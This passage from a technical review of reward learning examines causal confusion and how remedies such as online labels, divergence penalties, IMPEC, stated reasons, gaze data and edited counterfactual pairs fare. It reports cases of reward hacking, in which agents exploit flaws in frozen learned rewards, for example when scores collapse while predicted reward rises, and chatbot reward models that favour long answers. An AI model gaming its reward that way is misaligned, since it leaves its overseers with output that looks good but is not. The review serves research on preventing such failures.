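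The Feeding result isn't very surprising, since removing distractors didn't improve the policy there either. The measure, which sums the divergences in both directions, also counts some healthy improvement as distribution shift. Suppose a sixth of the training trajectories came from the expert, and a policy learns to behave exactly like the expert. Everything the policy does is at least a sixth as common in the training data, so the divergence from the policy to the data is at most $\log 6$, or 1.8. But the divergence in the other direction can be very large, because the random trajectories contain many states that an expert never enters. The estimate is also unreliable when the two sets barely overlap, because it then depends on how confident the discriminator becomes. A very large value, such as the one for hidden food, is probably meaningful, but a difference between 6.7 and 7.4 isn't.

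### Labels gathered during training

If the trouble starts when the policy leaves the training data, an obvious response is to label what the policy does and retrain the reward model. Christiano and colleagues did this by default in 2017. When they instead gathered all the labels at the start, performance was poor. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The early labels probably covered many lost points and few scored ones, because they came from an untrained policy, which loses nearly every point. T-REX's Pong reward, learned entirely from defeats, had a similar fault.

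Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from their most successful run in each game, which had learned from labels gathered throughout training, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any of the nine games, although a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse, and its game score collapsed while the predicted reward kept rising.

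Ibarz and colleagues trace these loopholes partly to timing. A preference between two 25-step clips depends only on each clip's total reward, so a model can place the reward slightly before the event that earns it and still fit the label. For example, if a model rewarded standing next to a treasure rather than taking it, an agent could collect more reward by waiting there indefinitely. Such tricks didn't last when labels kept arriving, because the judge soon saw clips of the new behaviour. The score did sometimes drop temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially with noisy labels, but they found persistent exploitation only with frozen rewards.

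Tien and colleagues got a less encouraging result. They began with a reward model and policy trained on their usual recordings. In each round they recorded ten new trajectories from the latest policy, compared these with each other and with the original recordings, and kept training both networks. After 50 rounds the test error was very low, but the policies still performed poorly.

| | Christiano and colleagues | Ibarz and colleagues | Tien and colleagues |
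|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first update | Clips from an untrained policy | 500 labels on an agent pretrained on demonstrations | A fully trained reward model and policy |
| New labels | Throughout training | 500 rounds | 50 rounds |
| What the judge compares | Clips of under 2 seconds | Clips of under 2 seconds | Whole trajectories |
| Old labels | Atari: only the latest 3,000 kept | All kept | All kept |

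The choice of task can't be the whole explanation, because Christiano and colleagues also used Reacher. With 700 labels, most of them gathered during training, their policy did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward, whereas the policy from Tien and colleagues' largest fixed data set rarely reached the target. Christiano and colleagues did remove the task's penalty on torque, but the difference in results is still striking.

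It is unlikely that the old labels swamped the new ones. With 120 original trajectories there are 7,140 old pairs, and each round adds 1,200 comparisons between new and old trajectories and 45 among the new ones, so the new pairs outnumber the old by the sixth round. With 324 original trajectories, that happens by the sixteenth.

The length of the compared segments is a better candidate. A label on a whole trajectory marks an episode of spinning as bad without identifying which part was bad, and many wrong rewards can fit that label. A label on a short clip narrows down the fault. The state of the policy when correction begins is probably more important. A policy that has already settled on spinning produces ten nearly identical recordings, from which the model learns that spinning is bad but little about what would be better. In the two Atari projects, the reward model received corrections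 while the policy was still changing. Policy learning may also have failed in the 50-round experiment. Tien and colleagues report its test error, true reward and success rate, which can't distinguish a bad reward from a bad optimiser. No one has varied these factors one at a time.

Later evidence suggests that fresh labels help but don't reliably fix the problem. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) trained rewards from scratch with online labels on simulated traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a small grid world. Performance often fluctuated or declined as labels accumulated, because a small change in the reward could greatly change the policy. Without the true reward, a user couldn't know when to stop.

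### Penalising the distance from the data

Another response is to penalise the agent for leaving the training distribution. Tien and colleagues subtracted a multiple $\lambda$ of the estimated KL divergence from the learned reward, with values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 10, but performance became even worse. They estimated the divergence with a discriminator trained beforehand on the original data and the behaviour of an earlier policy, and they didn't update it. Its output for any other kind of behaviour was therefore arbitrary, and the agent exploited its errors as well as the reward model's.

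In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) applied similar penalties for divergence from a base policy in traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations and in chatbot training. They also used a discriminator but, as in GAIL, kept training it alongside the policy. In all four settings, penalising differences in the states and actions that the policy visits gave a higher true reward than the usual penalty, which compares only the actions chosen in each state.

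They found that the chi-squared divergence often did better than KL and was less sensitive to the strength of the penalty. Write $k$ for how many times more often the new policy visits a state than the base policy does. The KL divergence averages $\log k$ over the new policy's states, while the chi-squared divergence averages $k$ and subtracts 1. A state that has become 100 times more common counts as 4.6 in the first average and 100 in the second, so chi-squared penalises the new policy much more heavily for specialising in something the base policy hardly ever did.

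The reference point may matter as much as the discriminator. Laidlaw and colleagues kept the agent close to a policy that already behaved reasonably, such as a model of human driving. Tien and colleagues used a data set that ranged from expert to random behaviour, and a policy can stay close to such data while achieving very little. In some of the same simulations, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that their reference policies were too poor for any of the divergence penalties they tried to succeed.

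### Training a new policy on a finished reward

Most papers on reward learning evaluate a reward by the policy trained alongside it. That policy may do well because the reward changed at the right moments during training, even if a new policy trained on the final reward would do badly. The frozen models in Hero and Private Eye had this defect, and Gleave and colleagues found it in their maze. The two versions of AIRL, an adversarial method designed to produce reusable rewards, trained policies with true returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as training on the true reward. New policies trained on the finished AIRL rewards got −27.3 and −30.7, whereas new policies trained on a reward learned from preferences got −5.6.

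In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) learned rewards in HalfCheetah from 2,000 synthetic comparisons gathered while a first agent trained. They varied that agent's total training time from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they ran reward learning ten times, froze each learned reward and trained five new agents on it. Training the first agent for longer improved its own performance but made the new agents perform worse.

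Their explanation is that a well-trained agent produces mostly good clips, so the comparisons include little poor behaviour and little of the transition from poor to good. A new agent starts out behaving poorly, and the reward model guides it badly at that stage. Tien and colleagues got a better result for the same robot using more varied recordings, which fits this explanation well. The explanation also shows a drawback of online labels, which follow the current policy and can leave the reward model with little training data on other behaviour.

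The mechanism was clearer in a grid world with two rooms. The first agent learned to stay in the rewarding room, so the data included little about the other room, and single networks assigned falsely high rewards there. Some new agents pursued these rewards and earned almost no true reward. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the first, because the five networks rarely made the same error in the same place. In a smaller, one-room grid world, longer training did not visibly harm new agents, although the EPIC distance from the true reward began to grow. McKinney and colleagues caution that remedies that work on such simple tasks may not work on larger ones.

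Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repeated the test on rewards that started from a flawed hand-written formula and added a learned correction. To find the errors, they compared trajectories from the current policy with trajectories from a reference policy. New policies trained on the repaired rewards came close to the best achievable performance in the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations. When training continued for more steps than the repair had used, performance held up in the traffic simulation and improved in the pandemic simulation, but eventually deteriorated in the insulin simulation. They advise training a new policy for as many steps as the repair used. This may work in practice, but the insulin reward probably still contains an error that a policy exploits only after longer training.

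## Remedies that change the data or the training

A label can correct a reward model only if the cause and its correlate predict different answers. In the earlier example, where $z = 3x$ in every training state, no label on those states can distinguish the correct weights $(1, 0)$ from the wrong weights $(0, \tfrac13)$. But suppose a judge compares a state with $x = 2$ and $z = 3$ to one with $x = 1$ and $z = 10$. The correct weights give a 73% probability that the judge prefers the state with the higher $x$, and the wrong weights give 9%. If both sets of weights were equally likely beforehand, one label preferring the state with the higher $x$ raises the probability of the correct set from 50% to 89%.

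Some remedies search for such pairs or manufacture them. Others ask people which feature matters, which leaves less for the labels to settle.

### Choosing what to compare

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces six grid-world tasks called Confusing Minigrid. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal square. The water ripples while the agent moves and becomes still when the agent stops. A skilled agent walks straight to the goal and stops, so still water is correlated with success in its recordings. A reward model that relies on the water would reward the agent for standing still anywhere. These three tasks are the same in training and testing, so only the policy's own behaviour can break the correlation.

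The simplest of the three has an otherwise empty grid. The second adds obstacles that appear at random and can stop the agent far from the goal, so a few recordings show still water without success. The third, Lava, has a row of lava squares with a gap to walk through. The remaining tasks use position or colour. In about 90% of the training layouts, the goal is in its usual place, the right door is in the top wall or the key is yellow, and these patterns disappear in testing.

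The recordings come from an almost random policy, an expert and one in between. Chen and colleagues limited low-return recordings to 10% of the data, since real failures are expensive to collect. A random pair therefore has at most a 19% chance of including one. Their method, IMPEC (Information-Guided Preference Chain), uses part of the labelling budget to look for informative recordings:

1. Train a Bayesian neural network on labels for random pairs. Each weight in this network is a bell curve instead of a single number, so drawing ten sets of weights gives ten slightly different reward models.
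2. Keep a chain of recordings ranked from best to worst. For every recording outside the chain, compute where each of the ten models would place it.
3. Select the recording whose place would reveal most about the weights.
4. Ask the judge to compare it with recordings in the chain until its place is clear. The network's own prediction narrows the search, and equally good recordings share a place.
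5. Derive a label for the new recording against every other one in the chain, add these labels to the training data and train again.

The measure in step 3 is the information gain. If $P_i(k)$ is the probability that model $i$ puts the recording in place $k$, and $\bar P(k)$ is the average over all $M$ models, the gain is approximately

$$\frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \sum_k P_i(k) \log \frac{P_i(k)}{\bar P(k)}$$

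The disagreement measure is zero when all the models agree, and it grows as they make confident but conflicting predictions. The full ranking then yields more labels per answer. Placing a new recording in a ranking of 30 by repeated halving takes about five comparisons but implies up to 29 labels. If the new recording shows an agent standing in the wrong square with still water, many of those labels contradict the spurious correlation.

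Every method had 300 questions for the judge on four of the tasks, and 600 on Lava-Position and Go to Door. The table gives the average true return over five runs, with the standard deviation. The last column is the p-value for IMPEC doing better than random pairs.

| Task | Random pairs | Pairs chosen by information gain | IMPEC | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 12.90 ± 8.20 | 7.33 ± 9.98 | 18.13 ± 2.15 | 0.10 |
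| Dynamic Obstacles | 7.17 ± 6.56 | 5.34 ± 6.75 | 11.78 ± 2.82 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.70 ± 12.83 | 13.33 ± 8.35 | 17.65 ± 1.97 | 0.08 |
| Lava-Position | 3.51 ± 1.26 | 3.60 ± 1.52 | 7.21 ± 2.20 | 0.01 |
| Fetch | 10.60 ± 2.85 | 9.93 ± 2.47 | 11.52 ± 1.17 | 0.26 |
| Go to Door | 1.58 ± 0.31 | 1.55 ± 0.48 | 1.67 ± 0.53 | 0.37 |

Chen and colleagues call this statistical evidence "not particularly strong". Most of the differences depend on how many of the five runs ended with a reward for the wrong goal. In a separate test with 25 runs per method, random pairs failed six times and IMPEC twice. A method that fails in 24% of runs has a one in four chance of no failures in five runs, so the averages in the table could easily have come out differently.

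Choosing single pairs by information gain, the usual form of active learning, did worse than random choice on four of the six tasks. This is surprising for a method that looks for disagreement between models. It is possibly because a Bayesian network of this kind represents small variations around one solution. If that solution relies on the water, all the sampled models may rely on it, and they won't disagree about the recordings that would expose the error. In the 25-run test, IMPEC without the ranking also failed six times, while IMPEC with the ranking but without the derived labels failed three times. These are too few failures to show which part matters most.

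Adding more random pairs also helps, but slowly. Some runs still failed with 900 pairs, and the results became as consistent as IMPEC's only at 1,500. Chen and colleagues count this as ten times the data because IMPEC started from 150 random pairs, but it is five times the total number of questions IMPEC put to the judge.

The chain also makes errors more harmful, because one wrong answer can put a recording in the wrong half of the ranking, and the method then derives many wrong labels from that position. The experiments used fairly reliable labels, and Chen and colleagues identify noise as a likely weakness.

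A selection rule cannot find an exception that nobody recorded, so *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) also lets the program change the environment. The program draws several candidate rewards from its current beliefs, computes how an agent would behave if each were the true one, and designs environments that make the resulting trajectories informative to compare. With the two cubes from the earlier experiments, such a program could in principle put a large blue cube beside a small red one. The method improved reward learning in a grid world and in route planning on real street maps, but someone must first make the environment adjustable.

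### Asking for the reason

A judge who prefers the large red cube could also say why. Hwang and colleagues, who ran the cube experiments, add a short reason to each label, such as "the cube is larger". Their method, ReCouPLe, turns the reason into a direction in the reward model's internal space. The network converts a trajectory into a list of numbers $\phi$, a fixed language model converts the task description into $\theta$ and the reason into $\psi$, and the reward is $\phi \cdot \theta$. The method then splits $\phi$ into a part along the reason and a remainder:

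$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2}\, \psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel$$

Training requires the reward from $\phi_\parallel$, the component along the reason $\psi$, to explain the preference by itself, while the reward from the remainder, $\phi_\perp$, should be equal for the two trajectories. For example, if $\psi = (1, 0)$ and $\theta = (0.6, 0.8)$, the reward is $0.6\phi_1 + 0.8\phi_2$, so the preferred trajectory must have the higher $\phi_1$ and both must have the same $\phi_2$. A looser variant only requires the difference along the reason to exceed the difference in the remainder.

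This alone doesn't ensure that the network learns to recognise size. If the larger cube is always red, the network can satisfy both conditions by storing redness in $\phi_1$. The experiments avoid this by training on several tasks at once. The larger cube is red when the robot has to pick it up and blue when it has to push it, but the reason is the same in both tasks, so size is the simplest feature that fits the shared direction. The background colours in the other image experiment also swap between tasks.

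The table gives the percentage of pairs that the reward models ordered correctly from camera images after the researchers swapped the colours. The last column shows the better of the two variants.

| Test | One task | Several tasks, no reasons | Several tasks, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking, trained on two tasks | 16.7 | 16.7 | 70.7 |
| Picking, trained on four tasks | 16.7 | 53.3 | 96.0 |
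| Pushing, background colour | 23.3 | 36.7 | 79.3 |
| Pushing around a wall, background colour | 11.3 | 22.7 | 90.0 |

With four tasks, part of the gain comes from the variety between them, even without reasons. The rest of the gain is still large. Training the network to score each reason separately was less effective than the split. The benefit was smaller when the models received lists of numbers instead of images. Accuracy on picking rose from 60% to 82% with two tasks. On pulling, one of the four tasks, the reasons made the model slightly worse.

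Judges wouldn't have to explain every choice. With reasons for only a quarter of the labels, the model ordered 78.3% of the picking pairs correctly from lists of numbers, compared with 54% for a plain model. Sixteen phrasings of the reason worked slightly better than one. But all of these reasons came from a program that knew the true reward. A person might give a false reason or leave out the real one, and the method would then direct the reward model towards the wrong feature.

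In *Masked IRL*, by a different Hwang and colleagues, a language model reads an instruction and marks which inputs matter. Given clear instructions, it marked every relevant input, but 21% of the inputs it marked were irrelevant. Including an irrelevant input is a safer error than leaving out a relevant one, since hiding a causal input did the most damage in Feeding.

Vague instructions are harder for the language model to interpret. When the user said only "Stay away", without naming the object, 47% of the inputs it marked as relevant were irrelevant, and it missed 9% of the relevant ones. The researchers then had a language model compare the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and infer which object the person had avoided. This reduced the share of wrongly marked inputs to about 30%, but slightly more relevant inputs were missed.

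On a real robot arm, the researchers used each learned reward to choose among recorded trajectories and measured how much true reward was lost relative to the best available choice. This loss was 45% lower than with a model that received the instruction but no masks, and 59% lower when the masks were perfect. The experiments did not plant one particular correlate, so they measure protection against irrelevant inputs in general.

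### Using where people look

A person playing a game shows what matters by looking at it. Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, added this information to the reward network of T-REX. Let $g_{ij}$ be the share of the player's gaze that falls on a spot of the screen, and $f_{ij}$ the share of activity there in the network's last convolutional layer. Training adds a multiple of

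$$\sum_{i,j} g_{ij} \log \frac{g_{ij}}{f_{ij}}$$

to the usual loss. Saran and colleagues intended this to penalise the network for missing what the player looked at, but not for using other regions. Because the shares add up to 1, it does discourage other regions a little. If the player looks only at the ball and the network divides its activity equally between ball and score, the penalty is 0.69. If only 1% of the activity is on the ball, it is 4.6. The loss is therefore much better at adding a neglected cause than at removing a correlate.

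Policies trained on the new rewards did better in 15 of 20 Atari games. The average improvement was 390%, with a standard error of 204 percentage points, so a few games with very low starting scores probably account for much of it. In Breakout, an occlusion map showed that only the network trained with gaze data attended to the ball. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player looked at two places, but the network did not attend to both.

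Saran and colleagues added a spurious correlate by printing the previous action on the screen, as de Haan and colleagues had done, but tested it only on behavioural cloning. The printed action reduced scores by 47.8% on average when training did not use gaze and by 34.0% when it did. It is still unknown whether gaze would stop a reward model from relying on a spurious correlate.

Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, repeated the test on Atari policies with a stricter loss. The loss takes the squared difference between the gaze map and the activity map at every point, so it directly penalizes activity where nobody looked. The gaze map also includes glances from just before and after each frame, with less weight, because players remember what they saw and often look ahead. Over 15 games, gaze improved cloning by an average of 13.0% on ordinary screens and 27.1% on screens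 showing the previous action. The larger gain with this correlate present suggests that gaze reduces causal confusion. Gaze doesn't remove the confusion, since in 11 of the games, agents trained with gaze on screens showing the previous action scored lower than plain cloning on ordinary screens.

The two studies disagree about how much the older method helps. On screens with the printed action, Saran and colleagues reported that their loss improved cloning by 571%, while Banayeeanzade and colleagues found an improvement of 0.8%. Differences between the recordings may explain much of this gap. Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded their own players because cloning had done poorly on the public data set that Saran and colleagues used, and improvements over a weak baseline look large as percentages. The more recent figures are probably more reliable.

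Gaze has no obvious use when the input is a list of joint angles. It also can't separate two features in the same place, such as the colour and size of a cube. In Breakout, it can't reveal that the network is rewarding elapsed time, as measured by the bricks. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say that their method isn't designed for confusion over time. People also sometimes look at score displays, which would teach the network that the score matters.

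### Made-up counterexamples

If the recordings contain no exceptions to a spurious correlation, one can edit them to create some. In *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge an agent's actions as good or bad and to mark the objects that mattered. Software tracked the objects, so people mostly had to deselect the irrelevant ones. The program then made copies of each frame, blurring everything except the relevant objects to different degrees, and trained the agent's value network, which estimates future reward, to give the same output for all the copies.

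The agents needed roughly a third less training experience and human feedback to reach a given level of performance in several tasks. Blurring or cropping frames without regard to the marked objects didn't help, and sometimes hurt. In a half-hour trial with people, marking objects reduced the number of judgements only from 2,405 to 2,026. Guan and colleagues also trained agents with a loss that matched the network's attention to the marked regions, much as the gaze methods do, but those agents failed in all five tasks. They suspect that this loss suits stable supervised learning better than reinforcement learning. It may therefore work better in a reward model, which learns from fixed labels.

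For an Atari reward model, blurred copies would only weaken the link between score and label, while pasting in the score from a random other frame would remove it.

For robot reward models that take an instruction, a simpler edit is to keep the video and change the instruction. Besides rewinding videos, Zhang and colleagues pair videos with the wrong instruction and label every frame as zero progress. A model that only measured elapsed time would get these pairs wrong. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a version with graded scores, in which language models write four commands for one successful video so that itceases to be a full success and earns 1, 2, 3 or 4 out of 5, depending on the command. Because the examples share the same video, its lighting, background and duration can't predict the score. However, the data also include shortened videos with lower scores, which might teach a model to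 give short videos low scores.

### The same fault in language models

Reward models for chatbots often favour long or neatly formatted answers, because the answers people prefer tend to have these features. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) use a language model to list the qualities that make an answer to a given question good, such as factual accuracy, and then to rewrite answers so that one of these qualities improves or worsens at a time. The rewritten and original answers form new labelled pairs. Improving an answer may also make it longer, so they add pairs in which both answers were written for a different question. They label these pairs as ties because neither answer is relevant, which teaches the model not to reward length or format alone. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* instead changes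 the network to separate features such as length and format from those that determine quality.

The edited pairs raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 81.2% to 87.8% for one model. On a second test, which changes the wording or adds irrelevant text without changing the meaning, the method did best on 21 of 23 kinds of change, although its training had included none of them. But with a Bradley-Terry reward model, an earlier method that mixes in answers to other questions did better on the hardest chat examples, scoring 69.2% against 65.8%.

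The two-input example shows why nobody needs to identify the spurious correlate, $z$. With squared error, the original data require only that $w_1 + 3w_2 = 1$. An edit that raises $x$ by 1 and leaves $z$ unchanged should raise the reward by 1, so $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$. This argument assumes that the edit leaves $z$ unchanged, but a language model can only approximate such an edit.

Srivastava and colleagues tested only text, but such edits could be exact in a robot simulator. Moving the target in Reacher changes the distance to it but not the arm's posture or speed, and the simulator can recompute the true reward. On a real task, someone would have to label the edited states or know in advance how the edit affects the reward. Image edits are harder because they have to change the cause without leaving visible traces, which could become new correlates. The tie pairs carry over to models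 that take an instruction, as the mismatched videos show, but a reward model for a single task has no instruction to swap.

### What each remedy needs to know

| Remedy | What someone must supply | Network tested | Correlate in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPEC | Recordings that include exceptions, reliable labels | Reward model | Planted: still water, position, colour |
| Reasons | True reasons, several tasks in which the correlate varies | Reward model | Planted: cube and background colour |
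| Instructions | Inputs that a language model can recognise by description | Reward model | None planted |
| Gaze | Eye tracking, causes and correlates in different places | Policy; reward model without a planted correlate | Planted: previous action |
| Marked objects | Boxes around what matters | Value network | None planted |
| Rewound and mismatched videos | Successful videos with instructions | Reward model | Not planted: elapsed time |
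| Edited answers | A language model that recognises quality and can change it | Reward model | Not planted: length, format and others |

IMPEC requires the least knowledge of the task, since its judge only has to compare recordings, but the data must contain exceptions to the spurious correlation. Most of the other remedies require someone to state what is relevant. This is usually easier than listing everything irrelevant, which masking requires. Reasons also depend on variety between tasks, much as the invariance penalty depends on variety between demonstrators. Fresh labels on the agent's own behaviour don't require anyone to state what is relevant, but they arrive only after the agent has begun to exploit the error.

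Planted correlates allow clean tests because researchers can reverse them and count the errors. They are also unusually easy to counter, since the designers of a remedy know which correlate it has to address. The evidence on correlates that nobody planted comes mainly from language models and from elapsed time in robot videos. None of these studies tested its remedy on the spinning arm in Reacher, the failed scratching task or an Atari reward model with the score left visible.
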